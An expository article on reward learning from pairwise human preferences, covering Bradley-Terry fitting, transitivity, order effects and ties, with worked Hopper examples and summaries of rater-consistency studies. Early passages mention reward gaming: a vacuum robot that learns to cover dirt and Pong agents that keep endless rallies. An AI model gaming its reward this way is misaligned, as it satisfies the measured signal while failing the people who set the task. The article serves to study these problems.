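# Asymmetry and Transitivity of Human Preferences over Trajectory Segments: When Comparison-Based Objectives Are Well Defined

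## How a reward is learned from comparisons of behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, to maximise the total reward. In the textbook version, a designer writes the reward by hand. This works for a game with a score, but much less well for a task like cleaning a room. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, and so may learn to cover the dirt up. It also gives a medical example, in which the designer must choose a finite penalty for a patient's death because an infinite one breaks the algorithms, but any finite figure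 is arbitrary.

Learning from comparisons replaces a handwritten reward with one inferred from people's choices. A human rater watches two stretches of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, engineers fit a reward function that would explain them and train the agent on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups who independently proposed it in 2011 under the name preference-based reinforcement learning. The newer term, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually covers other kinds of feedback too.

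Inferring a reward from comparisons assumes that the rater's choices are consistent. A rater who picks segment A over B should not also pick B over A, and one who picks A over B and B over C should not pick C over A. If the choices break either rule, no reward function fits all of them, and it is unclear what goal the training serves.

### From two clips to a trained policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the procedure that later work treats as standard. At each step the agent receives an observation and sends back an action. The complete record of an episode is a trajectory, and a contiguous piece of it is a segment. Human raters compared segments shown as video clips one to two seconds long. Earlier researchers had asked for judgements of whole trajectories. Using short clips involved about a hundred times as many comparisons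 but less than ten times as much human time. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than scores because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily.

One of their tasks was to make a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, travel to the right. The rest of this section uses three hypothetical segments of its behaviour. In segment A, its body moves 60 centimetres to the right and stays low. In B, it moves 50 centimetres and rides somewhat higher. In C, it moves 40 centimetres and rides higher still.

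A and B appear side by side. The instructions tell the rater to "select the one in which better things happen", and to judge only events visible in the clip. The rater answers with one of four keys: left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". The paid contractors who did most of this work took three to five seconds on an average pair. Suppose our rater judges by distance and picks A.

The choice becomes a label, μ, which divides a weight of one between the two segments. Picking A puts all the weight on A, and a tie puts half on each. "Can't tell" produces no label, and the pair is dropped from the data. When several people judge the same pair, μ can also be the share who chose A, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as a soft label.

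Next comes the reward model, a neural network that assigns a number r to each step. Adding up these numbers over a segment gives its partial return, R. (Other ways of scoring a segment exist, and the choice between them matters later.) The model turns two partial returns into a predicted choice with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) \;=\; \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}} \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}, \qquad R(A)=\sum_{t} r(o_t^A,a_t^A)$$

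Here A ≻ B means "the rater prefers A to B", and o and a are the observations and actions in the clip. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the original form, in which each item has a hidden positive strength p, and the chance that item i beats item j is p<sub>i</sub> / (p<sub>i</sub> + p<sub>j</sub>). Writing each strength as e to the power of a score gives the version above. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' Elo points to estimate the chance that one beats the other. The two probabilities for a pair add up to one by construction, regardless of how real raters behave.

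Fitting the model means choosing r so that its predictions match the labels. The usual measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, a sum over all the labelled pairs:

$$L \;=\; -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \Big[\mu(A)\,\log P(A \succ B) \;+\; \mu(B)\,\log P(B \succ A)\Big]$$

Suppose the untrained model gives A a partial return of 2.0 and B one of 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e<sup>−1</sup>), or about 0.73. The rater picked A, so the loss for this pair is −log 0.73, about 0.31. The loss would have been 1.31 if the rater had picked B, and 0.81 for a tie. The fitting procedure uses the slope of the loss to push A's score up and B's down, each in proportion to the remaining error of 0.27. A full step of that size moves the scores to 2.27 and 0.73, the prediction to 0.82 and the loss to 0.19. In practice, training adjusts the network's weights rather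 than the scores, so a change made for one pair also shifts the scores of similar clips.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the method as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the formula uses only differences, adding 100 to both partial returns changes no prediction. The level of the score is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a fixed average and spread. Under the formula, the predicted chance of a "wrong" answer shrinks towards zero as the reward gap between two clips grows, but people press the wrong key at some steady rate even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%.

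In the last stage, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the learned reward. The stages run at the same time. As the policy improves, it supplies new clips, raters compare some of them, and the comparisons are used to update the reward model. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start, the agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but never to score, and kept up endless rallies.

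With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots came close to what training on the true reward achieved, though each human result rests on a single run. Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on labels from a program that took its preferences directly from the true reward, so its answers were perfectly coherent. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on one task where they did better, apparently because the raters had been told to favour an upright robot. On most of the Atari games, human labels did as well as the program's or slightly worse, and often only matched what the program achieved with 40% fewer labels. The researchers suggest labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling as possible reasons. The experiment did not separate these, so it is unclear how much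 of the gap comes from incoherent preferences.

### Text responses, and the method today

Most comparisons now concern text. A response to a prompt is a special case of a trajectory, one that the rater judges whole. The prompt is the starting state, each word or word fragment is an action, and the finished response is the complete record. A single number for the entire response replaces the partial return, and the reward model usually produces it at the final token, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The rest of the method is unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that the loss used for language models is the maximum-likelihood fit of a choice model whose alternatives are trajectory segments. Comparing is easier with text because two responses answer the same prompt, whereas two clips of a robot generally start from different situations.

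The 2017 method is still used, nearly unchanged. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models from Nvidia, describes a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model and fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs of responses, one preferred over the other. A single pass through the data gave the best results. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) keeps the formula for segments but fits a separate reward to each user. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It still contains an implicit reward difference, so it depends just as much on coherent judgements.

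The labels are human judgements, so they should not be treated as facts from an answer key. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, people make them under instructions and time pressure; two reasonable raters may disagree, and a rater may favour the longer answer because it looks more helpful.

### Preferences as an order

Economists and philosophers worked out exactly what coherent preferences require long before anyone trained a robot from comparisons. The definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006).

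Weak preference, A ≽ B, means the rater considers A at least as good as B. Strict preference, A ≻ B, means that A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not. Indifference, A ∼ B, means that both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold. The rater who judges by distance strictly prefers A to B and B to C. A rater who considers only whether the robot moved to the right at all is indifferent between all three, and so weakly prefers each one to the others.

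A relation is complete if, for any two segments, at least one is at least as good as the other. A rater who cares about both distance and height but does not know how to trade one against the other may judge neither A nor C to be at least as good as the other. The two segments are then incomparable rather than tied, since in a tie each is at least as good as the other.

Asymmetry requires that if a rater prefers segment A to segment B (A ≻ B), they do not also prefer B to A. The encyclopedia treats this as part of what "prefer" means. A rater who compares A and B only once cannot violate asymmetry, because the screen accepts one answer, but a rater who picks A the first time and B when shown the pair again does violate it.

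Transitivity requires that if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C. The distance rater satisfies this, but a rater following the instructions that the contractors received for the Hopper may not. Those instructions rank the robots in two steps: movement to the right comes first, and if the two robots are roughly tied on that, the higher one wins. Suppose "roughly tied" means within 15 centimetres. A and B are 10 centimetres apart, so height decides, and B wins. B and C are also 10 centimetres apart, so height decides again, and C wins. A and C are 20 centimetres apart, so distance decides, and A wins. The rater has followed the instructions exactly, but the preferences form a cycle, with C over B, B over A, and A over C. Christiano and colleagues do not report a check for such cycles. Davies (2007), in *Decision Behavior*, recounts a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which a rule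 of this type described the choices of 11 out of 15 people better than any transitive model did.

Negative transitivity is less familiar and more demanding. If A is not strictly preferred to B, and B is not strictly preferred to C, then A must not be strictly preferred to C. Equivalently, whenever A ≻ C, any third segment B must lose to A or beat C (or both), because B has to sit somewhere on the scale. Suppose a rater looks only at distance and cannot see differences under 15 centimetres. This rater has no preference between A and B and none between B and C, yet prefers A to C. These preferences are transitive and contain no cycle, but they violate negative transitivity because differences too small for the rater to see add up to a visible one.

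A preference relation that is asymmetric and negatively transitive is also transitive. Suppose A ≻ B and B ≻ C, but not A ≻ C. Since B ≻ C, asymmetry implies not C ≻ B. Negative transitivity then implies that if not A ≻ C and not C ≻ B, then not A ≻ B, which contradicts the assumption that A ≻ B.

### When a score exists

A strict preference over any finite set of segments is asymmetric and negatively transitive if and only if some function u assigns each segment a number such that A ≻ B exactly when u(A) > u(B).

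If A ≻ B exactly when u(A) > u(B), then the preference is asymmetric, because u(A) and u(B) cannot each be greater than the other. It is also negatively transitive, because if u(A) is no greater than u(B), and u(B) is no greater than u(C), then u(A) is no greater than u(C). Conversely, suppose the preference is asymmetric and negatively transitive, and let u(A) be the number of segments that A beats. If A ≻ B, then by transitivity A beats everything that B beats, and it also beats B, so its count is higher. If A does not beat B, then by negative transitivity B beats everything that A beats, so A's count is no higher. For the distance rater, the counts are 2, 1 and 0. Lecture slides from Columbia University give the theorem in its other common form, which starts from a weak preference that is complete and transitive.

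The version with strict preference implicitly treats any pair without a strict preference as indifferent. It therefore doesn't distinguish "tie" from "can't tell", and completeness follows automatically.

Any function that scores items one at a time induces an asymmetric and transitive preference, whatever data it was trained on, so a reward model's consistent ranking is not evidence that the raters' preferences were consistent. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) states the assumption behind such scoring for pairs of images, which is that the preference depends on the quality of each image by itself and not on any interaction between the two.

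The Bradley-Terry formula also requires more than a consistent ranking. If C has a partial return of 0.5, the model predicts that the rater will choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 62% of the time. Together, these two rates imply that the rater will choose A over C 82% of the time. A rater could rank all three segments consistently and still choose between them at different rates.

### Three questions in "well defined"

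An objective built from comparisons is well defined only if three things hold, and they can fail separately.

The question of asymmetry is whether each pair of segments has one answer, given that people may see the same pair twice, in either order, and may have no answer to give.

The answers fit one ranking only if they are transitive. Wirth and colleagues write that a total order follows if exactly one of the two strict preferences holds for every pair, but the Hopper cycle meets that condition and has no best segment. Pooling raters can also produce a cycle, since a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each rater has a consistent ranking.

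A ranking of segments alone does not fix a goal for a policy, because a policy produces many segments, each with some probability, and the ranking does not determine how to weigh them. Suppose one policy always produces B, while another produces A half the time and C the other half. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0.5, the second policy has the higher average score, 1.25 against 1. If B's score is 1.5 instead, the first policy has the higher average, although the order of the three segments is the same.

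## Whether a judgement survives a swapped order or a second asking

By definition, nobody can strictly prefer A to B and B to A at the same moment. But raters sometimes give opposite answers when asked the same question twice, either because the two items have swapped places on the screen or for no visible reason. Whether such answers count against asymmetry depends on which of three meanings of asymmetry is intended.

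In the strict sense, asymmetry belongs to the preference itself. Nobody can observe it directly, because a screen records answers and not preferences.

Complementarity is a property of choice probabilities, meaning how likely a rater would be to pick each segment if they could judge the same pair many times. It holds if the probability of picking A when A appears first and the probability of picking B when B appears first add up to one. Within a single layout, the probabilities of the two answers always add up to one because the rater has to pick something. Complementarity therefore means that A is equally likely to be picked whether it appears first or second.

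A recorded answer is stable if the rater gives it again when shown the same pair a second time, whether the items are in the same order or swapped.

A rater can satisfy one of these conditions and fail another. Suppose a rater picks clip A 73% of the time, wherever it appears. Complementarity holds exactly, yet two separate answers disagree 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). Another rater, who always picks the clip on the left, gives the same answer whenever the same screen comes back but switches clips when the sides are swapped. This rater violates complementarity because the chance of picking A when A is on the left and the chance of picking B when B is on the left add up to two instead of one.

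### What the Bradley-Terry formula leaves out

The Bradley-Terry formula satisfies complementarity for any data, because the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) has the property σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1. The formula has no term for position, so it gives the same prediction for both layouts. If A wins more often on the left than on the right, the fitted prediction is a compromise between the two rates. A reward model has to score the clip regardless of its place on the screen, which is not part of the behaviour that engineers want to train. This rules out treating "A on the left" and "A on the right" as two different items, although doing so would make even the preferences of a rater who always picks the left coherent.

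The formula allows for a rater who changes their answer when asked again. The gap between the two clips' scores is fixed, and each answer is a random draw whose odds depend on that gap. If the clips' partial returns differ by one, the formula predicts that a rater will pick the higher-scoring clip 73% of the time and so contradict themselves on 39% of repeats. Two opposite answers therefore suggest that the gap is small or the rater is careless, not that the rater prefers each clip to the other.

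If A wins with the same probability p on each occasion, independently, two answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. So when more than half of the answers reverse after a swap, independent noise alone cannot explain the reversals.

### One winner per pair is still not a ranking

Suppose engineers remove the noise by asking about every pair many times in both layouts and recording the majority winner, with no ties. Each pair then has exactly one strict preference, as Wirth and colleagues require, but the Hopper cycle also meets that condition.

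The condition yields only an asymmetric and complete relation. Graph theorists call this a tournament, after a round-robin competition without draws, whose results need not produce a ranking of the players. Three segments make three pairs with two possible winners each, giving 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 tournaments. Six are rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. In general, n segments allow 2<sup>n(n−1)/2</sup> tournaments but only n! rankings. Five segments allow 1,024 tournaments and 120 rankings. Ten allow about 35 trillion tournaments and 3.6 million rankings, or roughly one ranking for every ten million tournaments.

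These counts show how little a condition on single pairs rules out. Swapping the order and repeating the question both test one pair at a time, so a rater could pass both tests on every pair and still have no best segment. The counts don't estimate how often human answers form cycles, since people don't judge by tossing coins.

### An order effect in numbers

Suppose A scores 0.5 higher than B, and the rater favours whichever item appears first by b = 0.8 on the same scale. The first item then wins with probability σ(d + b), where d is its score minus the other's, so d is 0.5 when A appears first and −0.5 when B does.

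When A appears first, it wins with probability σ(0.5 + 0.8) = σ(1.3), or about 79%. When B appears first, the true difference counts against B but the lean favours it, so B wins with probability σ(−0.5 + 0.8) = σ(0.3), or 57%, and A wins 43% of the time. Most answers therefore favour whichever segment appears first, although the rater's underlying scores don't change. Complementarity requires the probabilities 0.79 and 0.57 to sum to 1, but they sum to 1.36. A rater with no lean would pick A 62% of the time in both layouts.

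Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these answers turns A's win rate p back into a score difference, ln(p/(1 − p)). The result depends heavily on how the designers of the study arranged the pairs:

| Arrangement | A's win rate | Fitted difference (true value 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 79% | 1.30 |
| A always second | 43% | −0.30 |
| Each first half the time | 61% | 0.43 |
| Both orders, keeping only pairs with matching answers | 73% | 1.00 |

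Balancing the order recovers the sign of the true difference d however large the position effect b is, because the average of σ(d + b) and σ(d − b) exceeds one half exactly when d is positive. But the position effect still acts as extra noise, pulling the win rate towards 50% and making the difference look smaller, though not in proportion to its size. With b = 0.8, if A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, the balanced data give a difference of 1.78 for each of those pairs and 3.72 for A against C. Since 3.72 is more than 1.78 + 1.78, no set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces all three win rates.

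Keeping only the pairs on which both layouts gave the same winner cancels the lean exactly, but makes the fitted difference twice the true one. A wins twice with probability 0.79 × 0.43, and B wins twice with probability 0.21 × 0.57. The logarithm of the ratio between these is (d + b) + (d − b) = 2d. This filter also discards 54% of such pairs, because their two answers conflict.

Engineers who record which item came first can recover both d and b. The log-odds of A winning are d + b = 1.3 in one layout and d − b = −0.3 in the other. Half their sum gives d = 0.5, and half their difference gives b = 0.8. Sports statisticians estimate home advantage the same way. The calculation assumes that the lean is equally strong on every pair, which would be wrong for a rater who relies on position only when the items look alike.

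### Measured order effects

The measurements that follow all concern text, although the method began with video clips.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report results in which the second response won slightly more often than the first. Annotators working for the data-labelling company Scale AI rated two responses separately, then said which was better and by how much. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not call them equal. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar answers. Response 2 won 41.6% of the tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%, while the rest averaged to zero. If the two responses in every pair had been equally good, a bias of only about 0.13 in log-odds towards the second would produce a split of that size in a single rater's answers.

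Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Annotators may favour what they read last, or stronger models may have supplied more of the responses in the second position. The separate ratings show a similar gap, with Response 2 rated more helpful in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. That gap could mean the second responses were better, but it could also be an effect of position, because the people who gave the ratings saw both responses. Nobody judged the pairs in the opposite order, so the two causes cannot be separated with these data.

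In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether people's choices change when the order of the answers is swapped. They recruited 75 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker judged 15 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same question, and saw every pair in both orders within the same batch of 30, which made 2,250 judgements in total. The researchers counted a pair as biased towards the first position if the worker picked the first answer both times, and towards the last position if the worker picked the second answer both times. For humans, they report only the higher of the two average rates, 0.20. Choosing at random would give about 0.25.

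A figure of 0.20 does not by itself show an order effect. A worker with no lean toward either position, who picks the better answer 72% of the time, would pick whichever answer came first both times on 20% of pairs and whichever came second both times on another 20%. An order effect would appear as a difference between these two rates, but only one of them is available. The figure therefore shows only that workers reversed their answer on between 20% and 40% of pairs. This range may underestimate how often people waver, because workers saw both versions of a pair in one sitting and could remember their earlier choice.

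Some AI judges are much less consistent when the order is swapped. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had language models from four openly available families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare responses in both orders, with 1,164 pairs for each family. The judges chose the first response 77.8% of the time, and the winner changed with the order in 55.4% of pairs overall and 78.8% for Gemma 2. Awuni and colleagues point out that a rate above one half is too high to come from independent noise, so these judges depended systematically on order. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

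### Asking the same people again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their own choices. Participants compared two responses to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one that drew on personal information about them and one that did not. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%).

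People who had called a response "much better" repeated that preference in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), and those who had called it "slightly better" did so in 17 of 29 (58.6%). Stronger preferences would plausibly last longer, but with so few cases a gap this large could easily arise by chance. The overall rate of 68% (51 of 75) is also imprecise. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 77%, and it should be wider because only ten people supplied them. Some of the 24 failures to repeat a preference may not be reversals, because they include any changes to "about the same".

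An agreement rate of 68% is compatible with coherent preferences. Suppose each person has a fixed favourite in every pair and picks it 80% of the time. Two answers then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The test cannot distinguish this from people changing their minds over the three days, or from people having firm views on some pairs and none on others.

The noise also limits the accuracy that any reward model can be measured to have. On the "much better" pairs, an agreement rate of 73.9% corresponds to picking the favourite about 85% of the time, so a reward model that always predicted the favourite would match only about 85% of the recorded answers. The researchers trained and tested only on these pairs because weaker preferences were less consistent. Their reward model matched 72.8% of the answers.

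### Ratings that move without a visible reason

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the most sceptical account of unstable answers. They argue that many of the answers used to train language models express no preference at all, and that researchers should check for this before deciding how to combine the answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues start from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times correlated only weakly, as if many of them had no opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues call such an answer a non-attitude. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind; from a measurement artefact, such as the answer of someone who misread the task; and from a genuine preference, which should stay the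 same when the question is reworded or asked again later.

They accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. They object that a model of random choice treats this rater the same as one who has no preference, or one whose answers follow wording or position. This fairly describes Bradley-Terry, in which all three produce a smaller fitted difference.

The evidence is less direct than the argument, because Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed existing ratings from 0 to 100 instead of repeating pairwise comparisons. The ratings came from two data sets: PRISM, in which people rate chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is. They used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called the two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs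 were inconsistent (19.9%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are included. In an appendix check that applied the same similarity threshold to a pool of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent.

Similar prompts can deserve different ratings, so the cleanest cases are 44 in PRISM in which one person rated an identical reply to an identical prompt more than once. The researchers selected these cases because the ratings differed by at least 15 points, and the average difference was 35. The cases therefore can't show how often such large differences occur. One person gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four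 as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These classes depend partly on whether the researchers thought anyone could care about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classed every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude.

PluriHarms tested the effect of wording on harm ratings, using three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. But annotators as a group also rated the first version 15 points more harmful, so they may have seen a real difference between a request to raise reactivity while "ignoring alarms" and one to maximise power output.

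Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of consistency for their main result, which concerns the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. They divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance expected for randomly chosen prompts that the same person had rated, then split the annotators at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. *Position* reports that removing the less consistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful in 18.6% of cases.

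If unstable judgements lean towards leniency in this way, collecting more labels will not average the bias away. But the measure does not isolate instability. A careful annotator who rates a mild question about self-harm 10 and a dangerous one 95 has high variance within the theme, and so tends to count as inconsistent. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 prompts changed label when the simulation drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when it drew only from the less consistent half. The appendix does not explain how 18.6% follows from these counts. It also does not report how many labels would change with a random half of the annotators,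 and that comparison is needed to attribute the flips to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it remains open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

It is also unclear how far these findings apply to comparisons. Someone who rates generously one day and strictly the next will change every rating but may still rank any two items the same way. This may be why Christiano and colleagues found comparisons more consistent than scores. A swing from 10 to 100 in the rating of one greeting shows that a rating can be nearly meaningless, but not that the same person would reverse a choice between two replies.

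### What random order and repeated questions can correct

Random order makes position independent of quality. If software had randomly assigned the HelpSteer2 responses to positions, both positions would have held equally good responses on average, so a persistent gap of 5.1 points would have been an order effect. Randomising also prevents the worst results in the table above, where an unlucky arrangement nearly triples the difference or reverses its sign.

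Randomizing the layout does not correct individual labels. If each pair appears once, its label keeps the bias of the layout it was shown in, and these biases cancel only across many similar pairs. The shrinkage also remains unless engineers record the layout and estimate the bias.

Repeating a question in the same layout measures noise but cannot detect a position effect. A rater who always picks the left clip would give matching answers 100% of the time. Keeping only the answers that match would increase the error, since in the worked example the fitted difference becomes 2(d + b) = 2.6 instead of 0.5. Engineers therefore learn more from a repeat that also swaps the items. Developers of automated judges already do this. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, query their judge in both orders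 and average the two verdicts, so a response that wins in only one order earns half a point. Awuni and colleagues note that this remedy turns a pair whose verdict reverses into a tie, which erases any real preference on that pair.

Repeats are fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, a 5% rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per annotator to estimate each person's consistency, but that seems too few. With 20 repeats, someone whose true rate of self-agreement is 68% could easily score anywhere from 50% to 85%, and someone answering at random could score 65%. Pooling the repeats across annotators does give a useful estimate of the noise in the whole data set.

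Swapping the order or asking again does not correct an error that a rater makes every time. A rater who always favours the longer response will do so in either order and on any day. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" and passes every consistency test while answering a different question from everyone else. Reversals can also come from circumstances that the screen does not show and that raters imagine differently each time. Asking again under the same conditions will not reveal what they imagined.

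A forced choice also records a preference when the rater has none. With d = 0 and b = 0.8, a rater who considers two segments equally good picks the first one 69% of the time. Balancing the order makes the split even, but a rater who cannot rank the segments and picks one at random would also produce an even split.

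## Ties and segments that cannot be ranked

A rater may have no strict preference between two segments for any of three reasons. The segments may be worth exactly the same to them, like two clips in which the Hopper lies still. One may be better by too little to notice, as when one robot travels 51 centimetres and the other 50. Or each may be better in a different way that matters, as with segments A and C, where one travels further and the other rides higher.

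The keys that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors do not match these situations. Contractors were to press "tie" for clips that looked about the same, and "can't tell" for clips they did not understand or found hard to evaluate. "Tie" therefore covers both equality and unnoticed differences, and "can't tell" covers both conflict and confusion. In the Pendulum task, the researchers told contractors to expect many ties in which the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" in which it was off the side of the screen. For Atari, they asked contractors to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. A contractor who understood both clips but could not weigh them had no obvious key to press.

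### What each label does to the scores

Let d be the model's score for one segment minus its score for the other, and suppose that d is currently 1, so the predicted chance of a win is 73%. The possible records then affect d as follows:

| Record | Loss | Effect on d |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice of the higher-scoring segment | −log σ(d) | Raises it, with force 0.27 |
| Forced choice of the lower-scoring segment | −log σ(−d) | Lowers it, with force 0.73 |
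| Half-and-half label | −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d) | Lowers it, with force 0.23 |
| Discarded pair | None | None |

The half-and-half label has its lowest loss when the score difference d is 0, so it pushes the two scores to be equal. If raters choose at random when forced to pick between equal segments, their choices have the same effect on average. But most pairs are labeled only once, and a large network can fit that one random choice.

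If a pair is discarded, only the other comparisons constrain its segments' scores, which wastes information when the segments are equal. In some Atari games, many pairs of clips contained no points, and the program that stood in for a human rater called them ties. Christiano and colleagues remark that such ties still give the reward model a good deal of information as long as they are not too common. (A constant reward would satisfy every tie.) Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish equally good segments from incomparable ones, but their loss, as written, has terms only for strict preferences and so ignores both kinds of pair.

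A half-and-half label is accurate when the rater finds two segments equally good, but not when the rater cannot rank them because each is better in a different way. Suppose A travels 20 centimetres further than C, C rides 10 centimetres higher, and the rater cannot choose. If the reward is a weighted sum of distance and height, a half-and-half label makes one centimetre of height worth two of distance. If the same rater also cannot choose between 5 extra centimetres of distance and 10 of height, the same label makes one centimetre of height worth half a centimetre of distance. No single weighting fits both labels, so the fitted reward settles on a rate in between, and the policy is trained to trade height for distance at a rate the rater never endorsed.

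### Differences too small to notice

In 1956 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the standard account of preferences with a threshold. He imagined 401 cups of coffee, each with a hundredth of a sugar cube more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but most people have a clear preference between the first cup and the last.

Luce called the resulting relation a semiorder. Each item has a value u, and the rater strictly prefers one item to another only if its value is higher by more than a fixed amount, the just-noticeable difference. Suppose that amount is 1, and A, B and C have values of 1.4, 0.7 and 0. The rater cannot separate A from B or B from C, because each gap is 0.7, but prefers A to C, because that gap is 1.4.

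Strict preference is still asymmetric, because two values cannot each exceed the other by more than 1. It is also transitive, because if one item beats a second and the second beats a third, each by more than 1, the first beats the third by more than 2. Indifference is not transitive, so the relation violates negative transitivity, and no score that respects the strict preferences can give equal values to every tied pair.

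The Bradley-Terry formula handles this fairly well. Fitting it to the preference for A over C and two half-and-half labels gives C, B and A scores of 0, 0.76 and 1.51. These scores are close to the true values by luck, but the half-and-half labels correctly place B in the middle. Discarding the two ties would leave no information about B's position in these data.

A conflict between distance and height can produce the same labels. A rater might prefer a low robot that travels 80 centimetres to one that travels 60, but be unable to rank either against C, which rides higher. The formula again puts C midway between the other two, although here the rater has given no reason to put it anywhere. Now the rater compares a third low robot, which travels 100 centimetres, and clearly prefers it to the one that travels 80 but still cannot rank it against C. No semiorder allows this, because two noticeable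 steps put the 100 and 60 centimetre robots more than 2 apart, and C cannot be within 1 of both. Asking about such chains would therefore help to separate conflict from a failure to notice small differences, though each case would take several comparisons.

### What forced choices do to near-ties

Rao and Kupper's 1967 extension of Bradley-Terry is a noisy version of the semiorder. The rater perceives the true difference d plus a random error, and declares a tie if the result is smaller in magnitude than a threshold t. The first item wins with probability σ(d − t), the second wins with probability σ(−d − t), and otherwise they tie.

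Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, ask what happens if raters follow this model but the screen does not offer a tie. They assume that raters then choose at random. With θ = e<sup>t</sup>, fitting Bradley-Terry gives a difference of

$$\hat d \;=\; d + \log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)\,e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta\, e^{-d}}$$

The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so the fitted difference is too small. With a threshold of 1 and a true difference of 1, the rater prefers the better item 50% of the time, prefers the worse one 12% of the time, and sees a tie in the remaining 38%. Splitting the ties evenly gives the better item 69% of the wins, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry difference of 0.80. At this threshold, the fitted difference is never more than 0.43 too small, however large the true difference is. The arithmetic matches that of a position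 effect in a balanced design, so forced choices preserve the order of any two items but distort the gaps between them.

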